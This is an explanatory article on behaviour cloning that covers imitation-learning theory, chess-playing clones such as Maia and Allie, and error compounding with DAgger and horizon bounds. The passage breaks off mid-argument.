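# Behaviour cloning: learning from expert demonstrations, its limits, and its use in fine-tuning language models

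## Learning to act from recorded demonstrations

Behaviour cloning trains a computer system to do a task by copying someone or something that already does it. Engineers record what a driver, a pilot or a chess player did in each situation. They then use supervised learning, a standard machine-learning technique that fits a model to examples paired with answers. Each example is a situation, and its answer is the action the demonstrator took. The resulting program, called the clone, then does the task itself. The method is the simplest form of imitation learning, which covers every technique for passing a skill from a demonstrator to a machine. Engineers have used behaviour cloning for robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and companies that develop large language models use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

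### Basic terms

Suppose a woman drives to work while a computer in the car records the view from a front camera, the speed, and her steering and pedal use ten times a second. The *situation* at any instant is the camera picture together with the speed. Many researchers call this the *state*, but strictly a state includes more. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest set of variables that, together with future actions, determines how the system will evolve. A camera captures only part of the state, which matters whenever the driver sees something that the camera misses.

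The *action* is the driver's steering angle and pedal pressure at a given instant. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action a in each situation s. With a pedestrian at the kerb, the driver's policy might give 0.9 to braking and 0.1 to coasting. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in a drive, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in it. At ten decisions a second, a twenty-minute drive has a horizon of 12,000.

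A *reward* is a number that scores a result, such as minus 100 for a collision or plus 1 for arriving on time. The car's log contains no rewards, and behaviour cloning does not need any. The *demonstrator* does not have to be a person, or good at the task. Gammelli and colleagues also allow it to be an existing control program, a body of historical data or a mixture of several experts.

### The method

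Behaviour cloning starts with a dataset of recorded situation-action pairs, D = {(s₁, a₁), …, (s_N, a_N)}.

The second is to fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. The engineers choose a model with adjustable parameters θ, nowadays usually a neural network, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far a prediction lies from what the demonstrator did. For a steering angle, the squared difference will do. For a choice among separate actions the usual measure is the log loss, which is large when the policy gave a low probability to the action that the demonstrator took. Training then searches for the parameters that make the average loss

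(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(· | sᵢ), aᵢ)

as small as possible.

The third step is to let the clone act. It receives the current situation and outputs an action, the car moves, and the process repeats with the new situation until the run ends.

Training uses only the log, so the model doesn't have to control the car until the third step, and this is much of the method's appeal. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a case in which the demonstrator never touched the machine. Giusti and colleagues mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled the pictures with the directions the hiker walked, and trained a network to choose a direction from a picture. The network then flew a small four-rotor aircraft down a forest trail. This worked because the researchers chose a kind of action, the direction of travel, that a hiker and an aircraft share.

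Recording demonstrations takes more judgement than it seems to. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes in full an early experiment, from 1992, in which Sammut and three colleagues cloned the behaviour of people flying a simulated aircraft. Three subjects each flew the same plan thirty times: take off, climb to 2,000 feet, fly out, turn back, line up with the runway and land. Whenever a subject moved a control, the simulator logged about twenty values, including altitude, airspeed, heading and the control settings. The log came to about 90,000 events.

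It is hard to match each action to the situation that prompted it, because a pilot who pulls back the stick may be responding to something that happened a second or more ago or to something he expects to happen shortly. The researchers could not identify the true stimulus, so they paired each action with the state of the simulator a fixed interval earlier. They also kept the three pilots' data separate, since people fly the same plan differently. One pilot holds altitude with the throttle, while another makes constant small movements of the elevator.

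The researchers fitted the data with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which are nested if-then tests. They divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for each, one per control, with some hand-written code to switch between stages. One pilot's elevator tree for take-off pulls back hard on the stick if the plane is moving and the nose is still low, and otherwise leaves it level. With the trees in control, the simulated aircraft flew the whole flight plan smoothly. None of the trees represents a goal. Bain and Sammut found this interesting, but also suspected it was why such a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data.

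Most cloning simplifies the problem by treating the recorded state-action pairs as an unordered set. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, gives the formal justification that the state of the system fully determines the control action. He doubts this, because a human operator's decisions almost always depend on what has just happened and on a current goal that isn't recorded because it exists only in the operator's head.

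### Related methods

Reinforcement learning uses a reward and needs no demonstrator. The system tries actions, and training raises the probability of those that led to high reward. This requires a reward that accurately captures the task and a great many attempts, some of which may be expensive or dangerous outside a simulator. Gammelli and colleagues cite both difficulties as reasons to use demonstrations.

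Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations as cloning, but it infers a reward function that represents the demonstrator's goal and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. If a driver always takes a detour to the office, a policy cloned from her driving takes the detour too. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer a reward for reaching the office and find a shorter road. It might equally infer a reward for taking the detour, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. CeSIA's *Learning from imitation*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, points out this weakness.

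Plain behaviour cloning trains only on recorded demonstrations, whereas interactive imitation also needs the expert during training. In DAgger, the best-known interactive method, the partly trained clone chooses the actions, and the expert supplies the action she would have taken in each situation the clone reaches. These new pairs are added to the data for the next round of training.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. When those outputs are actions, distillation amounts to behaviour cloning with a machine as the demonstrator. This has practical advantages because the machine can label as many situations as engineers choose to give it, and it can often supply the probability it assigned to each possible action instead of only the action it took.

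### Language models as policies

These definitions apply to language models as well as to vehicles. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model receives the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and calls the model again. The model is therefore a policy as defined above, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. The finished answer is the record of one run, and an answer of 500 tokens has a horizon of 500.

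Pretraining adjusts a language model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a far smaller set of example answers, often written by people to show how an assistant should respond to a request. CeSIA therefore counts supervised fine-tuning as imitation learning, with a human expert at following instructions as the demonstrator.

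### Origins

The idea is much older than the name "behaviour cloning". De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace it to 1964, when Bernard Widrow of Stanford and F. W. Smith published a paper that Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* lists as "Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems". Widrow's favourite test problem was broom-balancing, which means keeping a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Course slides from Harvey Mudd College outline his first balancer, in which an Adaline, a single artificial neuron that adds up weighted inputs, received the positions and speeds of the cart and pole while another controller did the balancing. Training adjusted the weights until the Adaline produced a suitable force.

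In 1988, Widrow and V. V. Tolat published a later version that took as input two images of 5 by 11 pixels, taken a tenth of a second apart. A teacher supplied the direction of the push for 4,225 such pairs. A single neuron with a threshold and 110 weights, one for each pixel in the pair, was enough to balance the pole. Around the same time, Dean Pomerleau trained ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van, on examples of human driving.

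The phrase "behavioural cloning" came from researchers interested in skills that people have but cannot explain. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, gives the example of dockside cranes, which some operators handle much better than their colleagues and better than automatic systems, without being able to say how. The researchers therefore asked experts to demonstrate their skills instead of explaining them. Sammut dates the first demonstration of behavioural cloning to a 1990 pole-balancing experiment by Donald Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie, which is correct only if Widrow's earlier work is excluded. Bratko credits Michie with coining the phrase in 1993, and Michie used it to mean reconstructing skills from human performance data.

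In an experiment that Bratko reports, recordings of a skill produced better controllers than introspection did. Eight students practised balancing a simulated pole. Two who had managed it at least once then tried to write their skill down as a computer program, but after about a week their best version still let the pole fall. Later, one of the two gave a learning program two recordings of his own balancing, ten simulated seconds from each, and obtained several controllers that worked. The comparison is somewhat biased towards cloning, because by then he knew what system he was controlling (at first the students saw only four unlabelled bars on a screen) and had taken special care to demonstrate cleanly. The clone also behaved quite differently from him, reversing its push about five times as often. Bratko concluded that a controller can succeed at the task while giving little insight into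 the skill behind the recordings.

### Two disputed claims

Two claims about behaviour cloning come up again and again, and both sound as if they followed from the definition.

Early researchers found that clones occasionally outperformed their demonstrators. Bratko, summing up experiments, reports this in pole balancing, piloting, crane operation and electrical discharge machining. Bain and Sammut call it the "clean-up effect" and suggest that simplifying the decision trees removed the pilots' lapses of attention and the corrections that followed them. Others hold that a clone can at most equal its demonstrators, because training pulls it towards what they did. CeSIA claims that even a model able to find more patterns in a situation than the human demonstrator could will discard the extra information and sink to human level. A test of this claim must specify whether the clone is compared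 with its average demonstrator or its best one, since it might beat only the average. It must also judge performance by a measure that the training did not use, such as reward.

The other claim, that a clone cannot make use of incorrect data, seems to hold when the recorded pairs don't show whether each action was a good one. Minimising the loss then draws the policy towards every action in the log, including mistakes, so engineers would have to remove wrong demonstrations before training. Gammelli and colleagues list dependence on the quality of the demonstrations among the method's common limitations. They also describe variants that use poor demonstrations by attaching a record of the outcome to each one, while the model still learns by predicting the recorded action. Whether these variants refute the claim depends partly on whether training on a log that includes outcomes still counts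 as behaviour cloning.

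## Why a clone behaves like its demonstrators

Both claims turn on what a clone learns by minimising the log loss. For a single situation, a short calculation gives the answer.

### What the log loss favours

Suppose that demonstrators in some situation choose action a with probability p(a), and that the clone gives the same action probability q(a). Whenever a demonstrator takes action a, the clone's loss is −log q(a). Averaging over the demonstrators' choices gives the expected loss,

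L(q) = −Σₐ p(a) log q(a),

which splits into two sums:

L(q) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) + Σₐ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)].

The left-hand sum is the entropy of the demonstrators' choices, a measure of how unpredictable they are. It doesn't contain q, so training doesn't change it. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the demonstrators' probabilities and the clone's. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when q(a) = p(a) for every action. By this measure, the best possible clone therefore gives each action the same probability as the demonstrators do.

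The formula does not depend on whether an action was good. If one player in twenty leaves her queen open to capture in a certain position, the clone with the lowest loss does the same with probability 0.05. A clone that gave the blunder zero probability would have infinite loss if the blunder appeared even once in the log.

Suppose that in some position demonstrators play move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. A clone that predicts 60/30/10 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 (using natural logarithms), which is the entropy of the demonstrators' moves. A clone that predicts 98/1/1 loses only 0.02 when the demonstrator plays A but 4.61 when the demonstrator plays B or C, for an expected loss of 1.85. Both clones rank A first, so both score 60% on a test that checks only whether the clone's top move matches the demonstrator's.

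That check, called move-matching accuracy, is the standard measure in research on chess clones. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), which presents a chess clone that takes instructions in ordinary English, also reports "expected accuracy", the average probability that the clone gave to the human's move. This measure uses more of the clone's output, but in the example it wrongly favours the overconfident clone (98/1/1), which scores 0.59, over the accurate one (60/30/10), which scores 0.46. The log loss doesn't have this fault, and neither does its exponential, perplexity, which many papers report instead. The accurate clone has a perplexity of 2.5, about the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely moves, while the overconfident clone has a perplexity of 6.4.

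The derivation assumes a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrators' probabilities and a log large enough to estimate them from. Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, so a chess clone has to estimate p from similar positions. The derivation also doesn't specify who the demonstrators are. If the clone's input doesn't distinguish beginners from masters, the clone learns a blend of their probabilities.

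### Squared error and the obstacle

For a continuous action such as a steering angle, engineers often use the squared difference, and this produces a different kind of clone. If the clone outputs a single angle c, and the demonstrators' angles a vary around a mean m, the expected loss is

E[(c − a)²] = Var(a) + (c − m)².

Training can't reduce the variance, just as it couldn't reduce the entropy. The other term is smallest when c = m, so the clone learns to output the demonstrators' average angle.

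Averaging the drivers' steering angles is harmless when the angles cluster around one value. But suppose there is an obstacle in the road, and half the drivers steer 30 degrees to the left of it and half 30 degrees to the right. The average is zero, and a clone that steers at that angle hits the obstacle, with an expected squared error of 30² = 900. A clone that always passes safely on the left has twice that expected error, 1,800, because its squared error is zero half the time and 60² = 3,600 the other half.

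*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes an experiment on this case in which a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. Half of the 100 recorded demonstrations went left around the obstacle and half went right. The policy cloned with the squared error pushed the block straight forward into the obstacle.

The remedy is a policy that can represent several options at once. The simplest way is to divide the range of angles into intervals and train the policy with the log loss to predict a probability for each. The clone can then learn to put half the probability on left, half on right and almost none in the middle. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) uses 121 one-second bins to predict a player's thinking time, because a single predicted number would drift towards the mean.

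Intervals become impractical when an action has many parts. Ten intervals for each of a robot arm's seven joints make ten million combinations. Robotics researchers therefore often use generative policies, which turn a random draw into an action, so that different draws can yield different options. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, analyse how two kinds of generative policy can still fail. In one kind, the random draw is a hidden code, and ideally some codes mean "left" and others mean "right". Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution, which the clone draws from when it acts. If the penalty is too strong, the codes no longer distinguish left from right. A weaker penalty preserves the difference, but the clone may then draw codes that were not used in training. The other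 kind transforms random noise directly into an action. If that transformation is smooth, some noise values between those for "left" and those for "right" must produce an action in between, which here means hitting the obstacle.

Representing both options doesn't guarantee sensible driving either. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining noise step by step, could express both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent in complex city driving without a set route. To address this, the researchers brought back some ordinary regression in an extra branch of the network that they use only during training.

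### Sampling temperature

A clone that has learned probabilities still needs a rule for picking one action. Most software uses a setting called the sampling temperature, τ, which changes the learned probabilities q(a) to

q_τ(a) = q(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b q(b)^(1/τ)

before drawing an action at random. At τ = 1 the formula leaves 60/30/10 as it is. At τ = 0.5 the probabilities become about 78/20/2, and as τ approaches zero the clone always plays A.

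The same trained network can therefore behave differently at different temperatures. A perfect clone reproduces its demonstrators' habits, including their rare slips, only at temperature 1. At a low temperature it drops the slips that few people make, which is one reason a clone may play better than its demonstrators, but it always makes the mistakes that most people make in a position. Move-matching accuracy counts only the clone's most likely move, so it tests the clone as if the temperature were zero. In the example, a perfect clone at temperature 1 would repeat the human's actual move only 46% of the time.

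### Clones of human chess players

Online chess is an unusually good way to test these ideas because websites have recorded billions of games, with the exact position before every move and each player's rating. Ratings are calculated from players' results, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks, called Maia, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in a single 100-point rating band, with the lowest band starting at 1100 and the highest at 1900. It learned to predict the next move from the position and the last six moves by each side. The researchers tested all nine networks on 10,000 games from each band, leaving out openings, which players often know by heart, and moves by players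 with under 30 seconds left.

The researchers compared Maia with two engines that look for the best move. Stockfish searches ahead through possible continuations, and Leela Chess Zero combines search with a network that learned by playing against itself. The usual way to give an amateur a fair game is to weaken such an engine, so the researchers tried 15 search depths for Stockfish and eight stages of Leela's training. Stockfish's move matched the human's 33% to 41% of the time, and Leela's matched at most 46%. A weakened engine loses more often, but it doesn't make its mistakes where weak players make theirs. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version was the best at predicting even a fairly weak player's moves.

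Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players, to 52.9%. Even the lowest figure matched the best result of any engine. Each network was most accurate on players near the level it had learned from, usually one rating band higher, and less accurate on players further away in either direction. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, for mistakes of almost every size. This is expected from the derivation, because the blunders were in the training data and the log loss did not penalise moves for being bad.

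Later clones were more accurate. The table compares them on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game.

| Clone | Parameters | Favourite move matches the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using whichever of the nine networks is nearest in rating | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 23 million | 52.0% |
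| Allie (2024) | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 79 million | 57.1% |

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input. The table understates the improvement, because Maia-2 was trained on slower games. On the original Maia test positions its accuracy was 53.25%, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network, and on another test set its perplexity was 4.07 against 4.67. Its predictions also changed more plausibly with rating. The probability of the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating to the highest in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks. Those networks might predict a good move at one level, a blunder at the next and a good move again at the one after.

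In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) treated a game as a text whose words are moves. Their clone, Allie, is a language model that takes the whole game so far as input and learned from 91 million games. It also predicts resignations and thinking times. It resigned in 86.4% of positions where the human had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones but tended to be too short. Zhang and colleagues trained these predictions with squared error, and suspect that this pulled them towards the quick moves that fill most of a blitz game.

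*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) presents Maia-3, which uses one token for each of the chessboard's 64 squares. Its largest version has fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters, and even a version with 5 million parameters reached 55.4%. Like Allie, Maia-3 encodes a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for very weak play and one for very strong play. Its scale runs from 0 to 5000, so a rating of 1500 means 70% of the weak vector and 30% of the strong one. The rest of the network is identical at every rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that changing the rating only moves the blended vector along a straight line.

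### What the clone's input leaves out

Maia-3 doesn't receive the time left on the clock, and its developers dropped positions in which players were short of time. In a November 2026 paper, Dziwniel and Lu tested how much this matters. They trained two versions of a 23-million-parameter model on the same games, including very fast ones, and gave only one version the clock times. On about 1.5 million later positions, the clock times raised accuracy by just 0.73 percentage points, from 55.46% to 56.19%, but the gain was 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left.

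A model trained without the clock learns a blend of hurried and unhurried play, and its moves match neither well. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to measure how far each fell short of the best one, in hundredths of a pawn. People lost 60 on average when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. The model without the clock played too weakly when players had plenty of time and too well when they had almost none, where its loss was 14.9 smaller than the human average. The model with the clock came within 1.4 of that average.

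To confirm that the clock itself made the difference, Dziwniel and Lu kept the boards fixed and changed only the times. In positions where players had almost run out of time, people blundered at a rate of 11.6%, and the model given the real clock times blundered at 11.4%. When they gave the model false times that suggested there was no hurry, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

A larger version of their model also beat Maia-3, by 0.42 points on the kind of position Maia-3 was trained for and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble. The two models differ in training data as well as inputs, but shuffling the clock times removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. *Otter* (August 2026) provides similar but less controlled evidence from a clone that also uses time and the history of the game. It reports 55.23% for the full model and 47.61% for a version limited to the current position.

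Strong players also calculate several moves ahead, which a network that answers in one pass may not reproduce. Adding search to Maia made its predictions for players rated 1100 to 1900 less accurate by 5 to 10 percentage points, but search helped Allie predict human moves from a rating of about 2300 upwards. Zhang and colleagues also had four versions of Allie, along with Maia, play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Sampling at temperature 1, with its rating set to match each opponent's, Allie without search played at about 1134 against 1100-rated opponents but at only 2136 against 2500-rated ones. A version that searched longer in positions where a human would think longer reached 2528 against the 2500-rated group, and its average gap across all levels was 49 rating points.

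Carlson (2026, *Matilda*) found a larger effect among the very best players. He had Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's sixteen most likely moves, then trained a small model to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using those evaluations. On blitz games by people rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top move had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it, so the evaluations seem to stand in for the player's own calculation. In the 2500 to 2800 range, log loss improved by less than 1%, but most positions there had no engine evaluation, so that figure doesn't show how much calculation matters at that level.

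In Allie's live games, another version always played the most likely move, with the rating always set to 2500. It scored 1799 against 1100-rated opponents, compared with 1134 for the version that sampled its moves, but most of that difference could come from the rating setting. Against 2500-rated opponents, the two versions had roughly the same setting, and the one that always played the most likely move still scored 124 points higher, probably because of the difference in temperature.

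### Why 57% is not a poor score

A chess position offers at least twenty legal moves on average, so random guessing would match the human about 5% of the time or less. The upper limit on accuracy is also well below 100%. In the worked example, people play the most common move 60% of the time, so a predictor that names one move can be right at most 60% of the time, which the perfect clone achieves. Over a whole test set, the limit is the average share of the most common move among players whom the clone's input doesn't distinguish.

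Tang and colleagues note that the same player may choose different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues suggest that move-prediction accuracy levels off at about 50% for weak and middling players, whose moves are simple to model but inconsistent. They don't measure this limit directly. Their evidence is that a larger network helps much less at low ratings than at high ones, as one would expect if little predictable behaviour remained to be learned at low ratings.

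The limit also depends on the input. Adding the seven previous positions raised the small Maia-3's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players, and going back 31 positions added nothing more. Earlier moves probably reveal something about the person playing, such as a plan or a weakness. Including the clock has a similar effect, so some of the apparent randomness in players' moves comes from information the model lacks.

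It would be fairer to judge a clone against how consistently the people it imitates repeat their own choices. *Amadeus* (2026) mentions an example from outside chess, in which Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to build language-model imitations of individuals. They compared how well the imitations predicted people's answers to further survey questions with how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, and the imitations reached 86% of that level.

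### Whom a clone resembles

"Human-like" can mean that a clone matches a whole population, players of one skill level, or a particular person, and a clone that matches one of these may not match the others.

A population clone can have the right average and still misrepresent almost everyone, as the model without a clock did. It also learns to imitate whoever is in the data. Carlson checked the highest-rated Lichess accounts and found that declared engines and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76% to 98% of the positions in his data from players rated above 3000. A clone trained on those games without a filter would have learned mainly from machines. Players on one fast-chess site may also differ from tournament players, a limit that Dziwniel and Lu acknowledge for their own results.

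The evidence is strongest for skill levels. Maia's accuracy peaks near the intended rating, Maia-2 changes steadily with it, and Allie with search comes close to it in real games. But these models may resemble human players only in their moves. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity, and the classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever the rating. Retraining only the final layer, with the best moves as targets, raised accuracy at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. A beginner who misses a threat may not have noticed it, whereas Maia-2 at a beginner's rating still encodes the threat and predicts the beginner's move anyway.

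Matching one person is harder, mainly because each person supplies so little data. Early attempts to adjust Maia to individual players gained 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 games from each player, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. With 1,000 games, the adjusted model did worse than the original. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) first trained Maia-2 on a varied set of players with long records, then described each new player as a mixture of the most similar players in that set and refined the description. With 20 games from the new player, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%.

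From about 20 games, the same system could also identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy. Identification can be this accurate even though the gain in prediction was under two points, because it can combine weak evidence from some 800 positions. Each prediction concerns a single move, which depends mostly on the position and the player's strength. Carlson's results fit this explanation. When he added a description of personal style to a model that already used ratings and engine evaluations, accuracy for players rated above 3000 rose by only 0.2 points.

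How a clone should resemble people depends on its use. A practice opponent should match a skill level and sample its moves, because always playing the most likely move removes the variety and the rarer mistakes of real players. A coaching program can show a learner what people at her level tend to play and where they go wrong, which requires good probabilities for mistakes as well as for the most common move. Cheat-detection software must account for how people play under time pressure, or it may misjudge how suspicious a strong move is. Zhang and colleagues also hope that such models will help very capable AI systems work with imperfect people and under their oversight.

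A clone that predicts human moves better may be only slightly more popular as an opponent. When Tang and colleagues randomly assigned Lichess players to Maia or Maia-2, 41.2% of those who faced Maia-2 asked for a rematch, compared with 40.3% of those who faced Maia. Allie's opponents praised its humanlike mistakes but complained that it blundered late in games and sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. They all knew they were playing a machine, so their comments don't show whether they would otherwise have taken it for a person.

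## Small errors that grow over a long task

Researchers measure a chess clone's move-matching accuracy on positions from games between people. When the clone plays a whole game, its moves affect which positions come up, and one odd move can lead to positions that people rarely reach. Similarly, if a driving clone drifts towards the verge, its camera shows a view that rarely appears in a competent driver's log.

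The difference between the situations in the training data and those the clone meets when it acts is called distribution shift. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come independently from the same source. This is roughly true for a spam filter, where misjudging one email doesn't change the next one, but not for a clone, because each of its actions affects what it sees afterwards.

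### ALVINN and the missing mistakes

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a version of ALVINN that learned to predict a person's steering from the latest image while the person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour. The network had 960 inputs (one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 image), five hidden units, and 30 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

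Pomerleau saw that a person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there, so he generated the missing examples. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. The driver's steering would have been wrong for these views, so a simple geometric model calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

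The extra images also added variety on long straight stretches, where the network might otherwise lose the ability to steer through curves. For the same reason, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 examples, in which each batch of 15 new ones replaced old ones that had similar steering directions.

After about five minutes of training, ALVINN could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had not seen. Pomerleau doesn't report how it drove without the extra images, so we can't tell how much they helped. The extra images also corrected only for the van's position. On a dirt road with a ditch along the right side, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when the van drove back with the ditch on its left. This is an early case of causal confusion, in which a clone relies on a cue that correlates with the expert's action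 but does not cause it.

### How one mistake can ruin a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much distribution shift can harm performance. Suppose a task takes T = 100 steps, and the clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. After its first mistake, it is in an unfamiliar situation where the 1% figure no longer applies. In the worst case, it never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong.

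Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write this argument as a sum. With an error rate of ε, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs T − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), for t from 1 to T.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and the clone loses about 37 steps on average. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the average loss would be 100 × 0.01 = 1 step.

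The loss also grows faster than the task. Over 200 steps the clone without recovery loses about 114, three times as many as over 100. With a much lower error rate of 0.01%, doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps quadruples the loss, from 0.5 steps to 2. This is the quadratic growth in Ross and Bagnell's bound,

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a run and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the worked example T²ε is 100, the whole task, so the bound is true but gives no information. To bring T²ε down to a single step, the error rate must be 1 in 10,000 for a 100-step task and 1 in 144 million for the twenty-minute drive with its 12,000 decisions.

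Text has the same problem. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100 when it has to rely on its own predictions.

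### Recoverability

A driver who finds herself a metre off course can usually correct it within a second or two. To put this into the mathematics, Ross and colleagues let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They then show that

J(clone) ≤ J(demonstrator) + uTε.

In the proof, the expert takes every step at first, and the clone then replaces it one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u, and only when the clone and the expert disagree. If u stays at 5 however long the task is, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds at most 5 steps. If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

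Recoverability alone isn't enough, however, because ε in this bound is instead the clone's error rate in the situations that the clone itself reaches. A log of good driving doesn't reveal that rate, and an expert's ability to recover does little for a clone that wasn't trained on examples of her recovering.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to make the clone accurate in the situations it reaches. Engineers train the first clone on a recording of the expert. In each later round, the current clone performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the action they would take, and engineers train the next clone on all the data collected so far. After a set number of rounds, they keep the clone that does best in a validation test.

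In early rounds, the clone may be so bad that it reaches situations a better clone never would. Engineers can therefore let the expert take some of the actions at first and fewer over time, although Ross and colleagues found that letting the clone take every action after the first round often worked best.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off anywhere. A simple linear model steered five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps by the human expert, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen.

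In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain clone had never seen a position right up against one and often got stuck there. DAgger's clones reached the same positions during training and learned how to get free.

In the racing game, each round of DAgger took one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Twenty rounds therefore needed 20,000 labels, a little over an hour of steering at five decisions a second. Plain cloning on the same number of laps would take just as long, but DAgger also needs the expert to be available between rounds of training and to judge the right steering while something else controls the kart. On a real road, someone must also let a half-trained clone drive. DAgger is much easier to use when a planning program supplies the labels, because this doesn't take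 up anyone's time.

The mathematical guarantee requires far more rounds than the experiment used. With a limited number of runs per round, the required number of rounds grows with u²T². If u is at least 1, that means a million or more rounds for a 1,000-step lap, before constant factors. The guarantee also depends on how well the model can imitate the expert across all the situations collected, including strange ones.

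### Why longer tasks need not be harder to clone

The quadratic bound is stated for a given error rate and does not show how small that rate becomes as demonstrations accumulate. For years, researchers still took the bound as evidence that plain cloning is unsuited to long tasks. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a clone trained on a single demonstration makes no mistakes on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

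Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a clone trained with the log loss need not get worse as the horizon grows. They analysed whole runs instead of single steps. An error rate of 1% per step doesn't determine how many runs contain an error. In the worked example, mistakes happened at random, so 63% of runs had at least one. The same 1% could come from a clone that gets every step wrong in one run in a hundred, perhaps the only one in heavy rain, and makes no mistakes in the other 99. The average loss is then one step per run instead of 37, even though the clone still never recovers from a mistake.

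The goal is therefore to limit the probability ρ that the clone departs from the demonstrator at least once during a run. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the clone's expected total reward is at most Rρ below the demonstrator's.

If the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation, we can measure ρ without letting the clone act. The clone and the demonstrator pass through the same situations with the same probabilities until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same on the demonstrator's runs as on the clone's, and distribution shift does not increase it.

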